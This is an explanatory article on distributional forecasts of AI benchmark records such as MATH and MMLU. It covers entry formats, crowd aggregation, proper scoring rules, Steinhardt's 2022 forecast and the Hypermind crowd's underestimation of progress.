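# Continuous distribution forecasts of AI benchmark scores

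## What is a distribution forecast, and how does a forecaster enter one?

A distribution forecast, also called a continuous or distributional forecast, answers a numeric question with a probability curve. The forecaster spreads 100% of probability over every value the outcome could take, with more of it on the likely values. Because the total is fixed, a narrower curve suits a forecaster who is more certain of the value. The forecasting platform Metaculus opened the format to its users in December 2016 with the announcement *Me-calculus*.

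Forecasters have used the format for AI since at least 2021, mostly to predict benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and developers report how many their system gets right. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at UC Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the state of the art (the best result reported by any eligible AI system) on four benchmarks as of the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

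The two most relevant of the four benchmarks here are MATH and MMLU. MATH, from 2021, consists of free-response problems from school mathematics competitions. Its test set has 5,000 problems at five levels of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 1,324 at the hardest level on its page *MATH Level 5*. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. The other two benchmarks covered video recognition and the robustness of image classifiers to deliberate tampering. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus posted its own questions on MATH and MMLU with the same dates.

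In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for one of these questions, the highest accuracy on MATH by 30 June 2023. He gave a 10th percentile of 55%, a 33rd of 66%, a median of 73%, an 80th of 84% and a 90th of 90%. A percentile is the value below which the stated share of the probability lies, so he gave a 10% chance to a score of 55% or less and an 80% chance to a score of 84% or less. The range from his 10th to his 90th percentile, 55% to 90%, is an 80% credible interval.

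The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the same information for every value. It is written F(x) = P(X ≤ x), the probability that the outcome X is at or below x. In Steinhardt's forecast, F(73) = 0.5 and F(84) = 0.8. The probability density is the slope of the CDF, or probability per unit of the outcome. Steinhardt placed 30% of his probability on the 11 points between 73 and 84, an average density of about 2.7% per point, and 10% on the ten points above 90, an average of 1% per point. The probability that the outcome falls between a and b is the area under the density curve between them, not the curve's height, and it equals F(b) − F(a).

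An estimate of 73% alone would not have shown how uncertain Steinhardt was, because someone certain that the score would fall between 71% and 75% could have given the same number. A yes-or-no question requires somebody to choose a threshold beforehand. Drawing a straight line between Steinhardt's stated percentiles gives about a 31% chance of a score above 80%, and readers can estimate the chance for any other threshold in the same way. If he had only answered "31%" to "will the score pass 80%?", nobody could have told whether he expected 60% or 79%. Readers often want something simpler than the full curve, though. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* reports that policymakers prefer a central estimate with an interval around it to a row of probabilities for separate bins.

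### What counts as the score

Forecasters answering Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) predict the highest score that an eligible model achieves by 30 June of the given year. The rules repeat those of the Hypermind contest. A model may use scratch space before it answers, and its developers may train it in any way that does not use the test set. They need not release the model, but the result must appear in a paper or through a laboratory's official channel, such as a company blog. Steinhardt decides ambiguous cases, and he admitted some unease about both making and resolving the forecast. The rules in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* are similar, but they exclude any model specifically trained on MMLU data and use a public leaderboard to settle doubtful cases.

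The outcome is the highest score published by the deadline, so a forecaster drawing a curve can rule out any score below the current record. Unpublished results don't count, so the publication date can matter a lot. Google published the 50.3% result of its model Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day of the contest's first deadline. Had it published a day later, the outcome would have been near 7%.

The MATH rules also didn't settle whether models could use tools. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a feature that lets the model write and run programs. The result came too late for the 2023 question, for which the best eligible result was 69.6%, but it mattered for 2024. One reader of Steinhardt's forecasts pointed out that the Metaculus wording didn't exclude Code Interpreter. Someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH replied that calculators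 weren't allowed, and pointed to an early 2022 comment on Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), an older Metaculus question. The argument was that the problems are meant to be solved without a calculator. A short script can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand candidate answers until one fits, which tests the ability to write the script. The people who took the test for comparison had no calculator either. The person who replied didn't object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the underlying exams allow them.

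The restriction is reasonable, but it belonged in the question, and the commenter conceded that the newer question might lack it. In July 2022, Steinhardt had listed calculators among the possible sources of progress and gave about a 50% chance that somebody would try one if an industry lab published a paper on mathematics. A contestant who had read the older comment would have been forecasting a different number. Training data raised a similar problem. The OpenAI paper behind the 69.6% also contained a method that improved performance by about 10%, but that result did not count because its training used forbidden data. These disagreements are about as large as the gap between Steinhardt's median and his 80th percentile.

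### Sliders, mixtures and percentiles

A forecaster can't type in a probability for every possible score, so a platform collects a few settings and its software fills in the rest of the curve. Hypermind used three settings: the mode (where the curve peaks), the standard deviation (how wide it is) and the skew (how far it leans to one side). *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes the screen for an earlier Hypermind contest on AI in 2030, where users set these by typing numbers or dragging cursors. The resulting curve has only one peak.

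Hypermind also capped the standard deviation. In Steinhardt's contest, the cap differed between questions. One participant complained that it made both individual and crowd forecasts much narrower than they should be, "for no real reason". Steinhardt agreed that the cap could narrow the intervals but doubted that it explained the errors of 2022.

A curve with a single hump fits a benchmark record badly even without the cap. The record may stay exactly where it is because nobody publishes a better result, or it may jump by an unknown amount. A curve for MATH in 2023 that reflected both possibilities would have had a spike at or just above 50.3% and a broad hump higher up.

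Metaculus users can draw that shape. In the current FAQ from Metaculus, the steps are as follows:

1. The forecaster drags a square slider to place the peak and round sliders to change the shape.
2. A button adds a further component, up to five in all (a shorter help page from Metaculus puts the limit at four).
3. A weight slider sets how much each component counts, and the combined CDF is the weighted sum F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x), with weights that add up to 1.
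4. A table beneath the sliders shows the resulting median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, and any probability beyond the ends of the range. The graph switches between density and CDF.

For MATH, a forecaster could combine a narrow component just above 50.3%, with a weight of 0.1, and a wide one in the mid-70s, with a weight of 0.9.

Each component is a logistic curve. Metaculus first used normal (Gaussian) curves but switched in its *Numerical question updates*, because the logistic's heavier tails penalize forecasters less when performance jumps unexpectedly. The probability of a result more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 3 in 100,000 under a normal curve and about 70 in 100,000 under a logistic curve with the same standard deviation.

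The question writer also chooses whether each end of the range is open or closed. Forecasters can put probability beyond a bound only if it is open, in which case the question may also resolve there. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise an open bound if there is even a small chance of a value outside the range. Accuracy is always between 0 and 100%, so closed bounds suit a benchmark question that covers that whole range, but a question with a range of 40% to 90% would need open bounds.

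The software stores each forecast as a CDF at 201 points, which makes 200 bins. People set the CDF with sliders, while automated forecasters submit the points directly. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced that, for the spring 2026 bot tournament, the most probability a bot may put in one bin would fall from 0.59 to 0.2, the limit that already applied to people using the sliders. On a question running from 0 to 100%, each bin is half a percentage point wide, so a bot's narrowest possible forecast went from two bins (1 percentage point) to five (2.5 percentage points). Metaculus expected this to affect only a small minority of forecasts. It would restrict forecasts on a benchmark question shortly before the deadline, when a forecaster might reasonably be 90% sure that the record will not change.

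The platform of the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, also uses a logistic curve by default. Swift Centre's *When a question is in Forecasting* describes another mode, in which the user draws the distribution by hand and types in the share of probability that lies beyond each end of the range.

Surveys usually collect a few percentiles instead of a full curve. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sent monthly questions to a panel of 339 experts. One question was about the highest accuracy that an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, by various dates. The experts gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile for each date. This method is quick and needs no special software, but half of the probability lies outside the two outer percentiles, and they don't show how far it extends. An analyst who wants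 the tails has to assume a shape for them.

A forecaster can enter a distribution by assigning probabilities to preset ranges or by giving values for preset percentiles. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats in an experiment where 1,147 online participants forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate over a series of surveys. In the range format, they divided 100% among five ranges. In the percentile format, they gave values for their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Each person's accuracy was more consistent from survey to survey in the percentile format, where accuracy in the first survey correlated at .58 with accuracy in the fifth, compared with .26 in the range format. Scores from the three surveys in between accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy across the first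 and fifth surveys with percentiles, and 17% with ranges.

This is good evidence that percentile questions better distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, but not that percentile answers are more accurate. Part of the gap may come from using different accuracy measures for the two formats. Some participants also misunderstood the task and entered percentiles in reverse order, or made the five numbers rise and then fall as if drawing a bell curve.

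Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by entering the curve they believe, whatever the entry format.

### From many curves to one

Suppose two people forecast a MATH score using normal curves with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, one centred on 60% and the other on 80%. Each person gives about an 11% chance to a score between 65% and 75%. How should their forecasts be combined into a crowd forecast?

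One method averages probabilities. At each value x, the crowd's CDF is the mean of the individual CDFs, F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, call this vertical averaging, because it averages the heights of the CDF curves at each x. In the example, the combined density has two humps, and the chance of a score between 65% and 75% stays at 11%.

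The alternative is to average percentiles, which is called horizontal averaging. At each probability p, the crowd's value is the mean of the individual values, Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n, where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the probability lies. The two medians average to 70%, and averaging the other percentiles in the same way produces a single hump at 70% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The chance of a score between 65% and 75% is then 79%, although both forecasters thought that range unlikely.

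The example makes horizontal averaging look worse than it is. Yu and colleagues explain that the horizontal average is always narrower than the vertical one, which helps when the individual curves are too wide, while the vertical average helps when they are too narrow. In their tests on forecasts of Covid deaths, each method did better on different parts of the curve. The extra width of vertical averaging is useful when individual forecasters are overconfident, as Hypermind's cap forced some of them to be.

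Hypermind's basic crowd curve is a vertical average. The software divides the range into a few hundred bins and adds up everyone's probability in each. Servan-Schreiber and Balick also built an adjusted curve for the 2030 contest, in which participants predicted the crowd's forecast as well as the outcome. The adjustment raises the probability of values that were more popular than participants had expected. It also ignores any probability below 5% that a forecaster assigns to a bin, which is a coarse rule for studying the tails.

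Metaculus describes its Community Prediction in general terms as a median weighted by recency, which fits yes-or-no questions. For numeric questions, Metaculus says it combines the weighted individual forecasts into one community distribution function, which is again vertical averaging. It counts only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 60 forecasters, the eight newest forecasts carry about 46% of the total weight, so the crowd curve can move quickly after a surprising result even if most people never update.

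The expert panel uses both approaches. Its headline figures combine forecasts horizontally, taking the median of the experts' answers at each percentile instead of the mean. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues caution against reading 9% to 28% as an ordinary confidence interval. They also fit a curve to each expert's answers and average the curves vertically. The middle half of that pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%.

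They can use the pooled version to split the total variance into the experts' own uncertainty, 53% on this question, and disagreement between experts, 47%. In the two-person MATH example, disagreement would make up 86%. They acknowledge the known defect that a vertical average of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen.

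### How Steinhardt built his forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt arrived at his percentiles in a one-hour meeting with his research group in July 2022, and he published the reasoning with them. The reasoning started from Minerva's score of 50.3%.

The group first listed what could make the next system better. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, a majority vote that added almost 17 points. But a smaller version of the model produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts at least 68% of the time, about 25 points above what the vote achieved, so a better way of choosing among attempts could plausibly add 8 points. More fine-tuning data might add about 5, a better-trained base model 4, better prompting for step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5, and a larger model a couple more. Steinhardt estimated that if a large organisation made the effort, the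 gain would be 14 points at the 25th percentile, 21 at the median and 28 at the 80th percentile, giving scores of about 64%, 71% and 78%.

To estimate the chance that nobody would try to improve scores on MATH, Steinhardt counted six language-model papers with broadly state-of-the-art results since the start of 2019, or 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate (a Poisson process), the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers on mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of neither appearing would be 6%. But Steinhardt thought they were positively correlated, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH, so he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

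He then looked at the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022, which he calculated as 2.9 points a month. (An exact count of the days gives closer to 2.7.) At 2.9 points a month, the record would reach 85%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he assumed 60% of that pace and got 71%, the same as his median from the list of improvements. The 60% was itself a guess, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

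He also raised his forecast because arithmetic errors accounted for about 15 points of Minerva's lost accuracy and looked fairly easy to fix, and because he had underestimated progress before.

A strict mixture of the 12% chance of no progress and the 88% chance of the listed gains would have a median of about 69%. Steinhardt combined everything by intuition and got a median of 71%. He then looked at Metaculus, where the crowd's median was 74% and its 75th percentile was 83%, and moved his forecast partway toward the crowd's.

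| Percentile | Before the shift towards Metaculus | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | not stated | 55% |
| 12th | 55% | not stated |
| 33rd | 63% | 66% |
| 50th | 71% | 73% |
| 80th | 80% | 84% |
| 90th | 89% | 90% |

Finally, he used the Metaculus sliders to enter these percentiles, which he could only roughly match. He did not adjust his forecast towards the Hypermind crowd, whose median for the same question was then 64.1%.

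## How is a distribution scored once the result is known?

The best eligible result on MATH by 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, which was 3.4 points below Steinhardt's median and 5.5 points above the Hypermind crowd's July 2022 median. Those gaps don't reflect how wide the two curves were. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the whole curve and the outcome into one number.

Forecasters adapt to the scoring rule, so the rule needs to be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by submitting the distribution they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a proper rule strictly proper if every other submission has a worse expected score.

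Some natural-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. On whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. If the score is instead the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the honest forecast has the highest average, at −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

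### The log score

For a curve, the log score is ln f(y), where y is the outcome and f(y) is the density that the forecaster gave to it. Higher is better, although some statistical software reverses the sign. A forecaster who believes g but submits f should expect to lose

∫ g(x) ln[g(x) / f(x)] dx

compared with submitting g. This loss is never negative and is zero only when the two curves are the same, so the log score is strictly proper.

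The percentiles in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) place 17% of the probability on the seven points between 66% and 73%. Linear interpolation of the CDF between those scores puts the result of 69.6% at about the 42nd percentile, close to the 41st that Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The density there is 17/7, or about 2.43% per point. A flat forecast from 0 to 100% has a density of 1% per point, so Steinhardt's forecast beat it by ln 2.43, or about 0.89, on the log score.

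The score depends on the assumption that the CDF is a straight line between stated percentiles. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) used 6,864 expert estimates to test two ways of filling in the curve between percentiles, one of which amounts to drawing these straight lines. Neither could effectively predict where an expert had put a percentile that the researchers had removed. If Steinhardt's real density at 69.6% was a quarter lower than the straight line implies, his lead over the flat forecast was 0.60 instead of 0.89.

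### How Metaculus applies it

Metaculus measures density relative to the question's range, so a flat forecast has a height of 1. It adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve and limits the peak to about 35. On a question running from 0 to 100%, the minimum density is therefore 0.01% per percentage point and the maximum is about 35%. Without the added layer, a forecaster who gave the outcome no probability would score minus infinity.

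The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled the same problem differently in its flu forecasting contest, by cutting off log scores at −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this makes the rule improper. Once the penalty stops growing, a forecaster can move the last bit of probability from unlikely values to other values without increasing the penalty. Metaculus avoids this by putting its floor into the curve itself.

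If the outcome falls beyond an open end of the range, the forecast has no density there, so Metaculus scores it like a yes/no question on whether the value would pass that bound. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to a record above an upper bound of 90% would score ln 0.2, or −1.6, whether the record turned out to be 91% or 99%.

Raw log scores are hard to read, so the site rescales them. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one, and Metaculus gives its formula for numeric questions as

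baseline score = 100 × [ln f(y) − ln b] / 2

where b is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 so that numeric and yes-or-no questions have roughly the same average score. The worst possible score is −230, and the best is +183, which requires two open ends. Steinhardt's density of 2.43 would earn +44 on a closed range from 0 to 100%. The median score on resolved numeric questions was +14 as of November 2023.

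The +44 somewhat overstates how good the forecast was. The MATH record was already known to be 50.3% in July 2022, so half of the flat forecast's probability was on impossible values. If the range had started at 50.3%, the same forecast would have scored about +9. This makes baseline scores hard to compare across questions with different ranges.

The peer score avoids this by comparing forecasters on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, so all the peer scores on a question add up to zero. The general formula doesn't divide by two, but the published limits for numeric questions, +408 and −408, only make sense if Metaculus halves peer scores on those questions too.

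Metaculus averages both scores over the question's planned lifetime. A forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the score is 0 before a person's first forecast. If the question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as 0. This lowers the average of someone who was right, but without it forecasters could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early resolution. In Metaculus's example, an employee sees a 20% chance of losing their job at a review this week and a small chance later in the year. If the average stopped at resolution, claiming 99% this week and then dropping to 5% would earn +68 on average, compared with +36 for honest forecasts. With the zeros included, the honest forecasts average +56 and the exaggerated ones +48. If scoring stopped at resolution, the same strategy would also work on "will any model pass 90% on MATH by June 2025?", which can only resolve early as a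 yes.

### Credit for coming close

The log score depends only on the height of the forecast's density curve at the outcome. If the result is 69.6%, probability placed at 69% raises the score no more than probability placed at 20%. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that depends on that height alone.

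The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx

Here F is the forecast CDF, and 1{x ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. CRPS squares the gap between them at each threshold x and adds up the results over all thresholds. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces CRPS to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and notes that it is strictly proper. Lower scores are better, and on a benchmark question they are in percentage points.

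Steinhardt's CRPS for MATH was about 3.7 points, assuming straight lines between his percentiles and a curve that runs from 50.3% to 100%. A flat forecast from 0 to 100% would have scored 12.2. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is the distance from that number to the outcome, so putting it all on 73% would have scored 3.4 and beaten Steinhardt. Under the log score, the same forecast would have done very badly, with a baseline score of −230 on Metaculus even after the floor. Steinhardt was still right to submit a curve, because given his beliefs, the single number had a worse expected score under CRPS too.

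### Scoring a few percentiles

Surveys that collect only three or five percentiles don't provide a density or a full CDF. The pinball score works on each percentile separately. If q is the forecaster's value for the percentile at level τ, the score is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

The pinball score grades a forecast q for a single percentile, and lower scores are better. For a 90th percentile, each point by which the outcome exceeds q adds 0.9 to the score, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.1. Raising q slightly therefore improves the score on average as long as the outcome has more than a 10% chance of exceeding q, so the best choice is the forecaster's real 90th percentile. Steinhardt's five pinball scores for MATH, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, were 1.46, 1.19, 1.70, 2.88 and 2.04. Twice their average is 3.7, which matches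 the CRPS to one decimal place. Twice the average pinball score always converges to the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced percentiles grows, but with five uneven ones the match is partly luck.

The interval score serves the same purpose for a central interval from l to u. If the forecaster gives the interval a probability of 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus 2/α for every point the outcome falls outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 per point. Steinhardt's interval of 55% to 90% contained the result, so its score was its width, 35. A result of 95%, 5 points above the interval, would have raised the score to 85. Bracher and colleagues combine several intervals and the median into a weighted interval score, which approximates CRPS.

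### How much the choice of rule matters

Suppose two people forecast the MMLU record for June 2022, which turned out to be 67.5%. Both use normal curves centred on 57%, one with a standard deviation of 4 points and the other with 10. These standard deviations are invented for illustration.

| Score | Narrow curve, outcome 67.5% | Wide curve, outcome 67.5% | Narrow curve, outcome 57% | Wide curve, outcome 57% |
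|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −5.75 | −3.77 | −2.31 | −3.22 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 8.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% interval score (lower is better) | 64.0 | 25.6 | 10.3 | 25.6 |

The wide curve scores better under all three rules when the outcome is 67.5%. Its lead under the log score is 1.98. If the outcome had been exactly 57%, the narrow curve would have led by only 0.92. Under CRPS the two margins are much closer to each other, at 1.9 and 1.4 points. If these were the only two forecasters on a Metaculus question, the wide curve's peer score would be about +98 for an outcome of 67.5% and −46 for 57%.

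The difference also appears in expected scores. Someone who believes in the wide curve but submits the narrow one should expect to lose 1.71 on the log score, while someone who does the opposite should expect to lose only 0.50. Under CRPS, the expected loss is 0.69 points for either mistake. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) likewise describe CRPS as penalizing over- and underconfidence similarly and the log score as penalizing overconfidence severely, in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*.

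The two kinds of rule can also rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count that turns out to be 190, far above the mean of either forecast. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The first does better on the log score, −9.37 to −9.69, because its wider spread gives 190 slightly more probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score, 87.8 to 103.9, because its percentiles are generally closer to 190. An AI benchmark record that lands far above every forecast is the same kind of case.

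On actual AI questions, CRPS and the log score have ranked forecasts in the same order but with gaps of different sizes. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred, writing for Metaculus, scored the site's two aggregate forecasts, the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, on 88 resolved numeric questions about AI. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme. With every question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103. Their log scores were 0.969 and 0.842. Lower is better for CRPS and higher is better for these log scores, so the Community Prediction did better on both. One reader thought the order had reversed because they assumed lower log scores were better, and corrected their comment after one of the analysts explained the scoring.

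The analyst considered the two forecasts roughly level on CRPS and the Community Prediction clearly better on the log score. On the questions with the worst scores, the Community Prediction was already overconfident, and making it more extreme made those scores worse. CRPS on this scale can't exceed 1, so the score of a forecast that has already missed badly can't get much worse, whereas the log score's penalty has no upper limit.

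Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Bracher and colleagues cite Winkler's argument that rules based only on the density a forecast gave the outcome suit questions of inference, while giving credit for coming close makes sense for many decisions. The Metaculus analyst thought the log score had more appealing theoretical properties but probably added noise in practice. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy* compared CRPS with four statistical tests on simulated biased estimates and found that CRPS overlooked important biases. For AI benchmarks, where the worry is overconfidence about sudden jumps, the log score is more informative than CRPS when a full curve is available.

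### Prizes

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. But contestants may care more about the prize, which some contests award by rank. Metaculus told entrants in a tournament on AI progress that reporting their true beliefs would give them the highest expected score, but it divided the $43,500 prize pool by final rank. An entrant in the middle of the rankings may therefore win more by gambling on an unusual forecast.

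*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) proves that in contests where the top score wins, the best forecaster can sometimes gain by submitting more moderate probabilities than they believe. Adding more questions does not necessarily remove this incentive. In a contest between two people, both will be approximately truthful if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about each other's ability.

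Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question. It also encourages risk-taking, because a guaranteed total of 100 squares to 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 averages 20,000 after squaring. Metaculus calls the method essentially proper for a tournament with enough independent questions, where luck largely cancels out. Benchmark questions don't meet that condition well, because one strong new model can set the record on several at once. Metaculus can reduce the weight of highly correlated questions.

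Any fixed prize pool also discourages people from sharing their reasoning, because a rival who learns from it takes a larger share. One entrant in a Hypermind contest on AI complained about this but posted links to their own reasoning anyway. Forecasters can also copy the crowd, so Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions.

### Calibration takes many questions

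Steinhardt's MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and his MMLU result at his 66th. Both were inside his central 80% range, though he noted that there were only two of them. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes will get two out of two 64% of the time, and one whose intervals contain only half will still do so 25% of the time. A single result is much more informative when it falls far into the tail of the distribution, since a calibrated forecaster sees an outcome above their 99th percentile once in a hundred questions.

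Over many questions, the simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contained the outcome. With 50 independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain 40 outcomes, give or take three. If the intervals are too narrow and each has only a 60% chance of containing the outcome, they would contain about 30. Metaculus also uses "coverage" for the share of a question's lifetime during which a person had an active forecast.

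Bosse and colleagues recommend checking calibration by recording the percentile of its forecast distribution at which each outcome fell (the probability integral transform) and plotting these percentiles in a histogram. Calibrated forecasts produce a flat histogram, with as many outcomes between the 0th and 10th percentiles as between the 40th and 50th. If the distributions were too narrow, outcomes cluster at both ends, and if they were too wide, outcomes cluster in the middle. If a forecaster keeps underestimating progress, outcomes cluster near the 100th percentile.

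A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, because very wide curves can be calibrated on average and still give readers almost no information. Bosse and colleagues therefore also look at sharpness, meaning how narrow the curves are. They advise against formal statistical tests of calibration in most applied work because forecast errors are often correlated. Steinhardt's two results have this problem too, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics set the MATH record.

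## What did the Hypermind and Metaculus forecasts on MATH and MMLU show?

Steinhardt's group commissioned the Hypermind contest, Arising Intelligence. It had four questions about benchmarks and two about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use for machine learning. Its prizes totalled $30,000, rising from $3,000 for forecasts of June 2022 to $12,000 for forecasts of June 2025. The first round was open from August to the end of September 2021.

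Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark. Steinhardt described them as professionals who earn money from accurate forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, on their blog Planned Obsolescence, called them superforecasters, a term for generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments. That label is probably too generous, since anyone could sign up. One participant later objected to the label because the pay was poor and the software was awkward.

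The record on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%.

Steinhardt had helped create the benchmark and thought these numbers surprisingly high. The computer science students who took the test for comparison scored between 40% and 90%. The paper that introduced MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it. He wrote that he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems and very impressed by one that solved 80%. On the crowd's trend, models would reach 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". Even so, he raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years.

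Eli Lifland, a contestant who has ranked first on the forecasting platform INFER, expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anybody could join.

### June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
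| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Something Something v2 tests whether a system can name the action in short videos of people doing simple things with everyday objects. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how many small images a classifier still labels correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. Both results were somewhat in the tails of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given values like these a real chance.

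The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. A well-calibrated forecaster answering four independent questions would miss two or more 90% intervals about 5% of the time. Two misses alone are therefore only moderate evidence against the crowd's calibration, but the size of the MATH error makes the evidence much stronger. According to Planned Obsolescence, the crowd considered even a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

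The MMLU record rose fairly steadily, and the crowd underestimated the climb. DeepMind's language model Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, already above the crowd's forecast for the following June, and its successor Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. On MATH, however, almost the whole gain came from one system, Google's Minerva, on the day of the deadline.

The MATH miss was more than an accident of timing. A day's delay in Minerva's release would have helped only the 2022 forecast, because the model's score was also far above the crowd's forecasts for 2023 and 2024, and within two points of the one for 2025.

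The direction of the errors also worried Steinhardt. Progress was faster than expected on the three capabilities benchmarks and slower on robustness, which he regards as a safety property.

### Why did the forecasters miss?

The prizes may have been too small to motivate much work. Steinhardt calculated that the average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each of its four dates. The first date paid less than this average because the later dates paid more. If the six questions shared the 2022 money equally, each had $500 in prizes, or about $8 per participant.

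Hypermind's cap on the standard deviation is another possible cause. In his notes on the MMLU question, Lifland wrote "Why is the max SD so low???" He later gave a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's. He didn't think it would have done the same for MATH, where he hadn't used the full width available. He would have put more weight on high MATH scores if he could have combined several curves, as on Metaculus, but he was 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

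Lifland's record on Metaculus also suggests that the cap was only part of the problem. He could draw much wider curves there, but the outcomes of numeric questions still fell too often among the values he had considered least likely, and he concluded that his tails were too short on average. His yes-or-no forecasts didn't have this problem, since nearly all of those below 5% or above 95% turned out right. He suggested adding a wide component with a low weight to numeric forecasts, to allow for possibilities the forecaster hasn't thought of.

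Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026. He chose the group for its track record and its interest in AI. Its members used a tool that accepted any shape of distribution. Their 75th percentile was around 50.3%, meaning they gave about a 25% chance to a higher score by 2026. Minerva reached that level four years early.

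Samotsvety's forecast is the best evidence that low pay and the cap don't explain the forecasting error on MATH. But it is only one forecast of one benchmark, and it isn't fully independent of Lifland's, because he belongs to Samotsvety.

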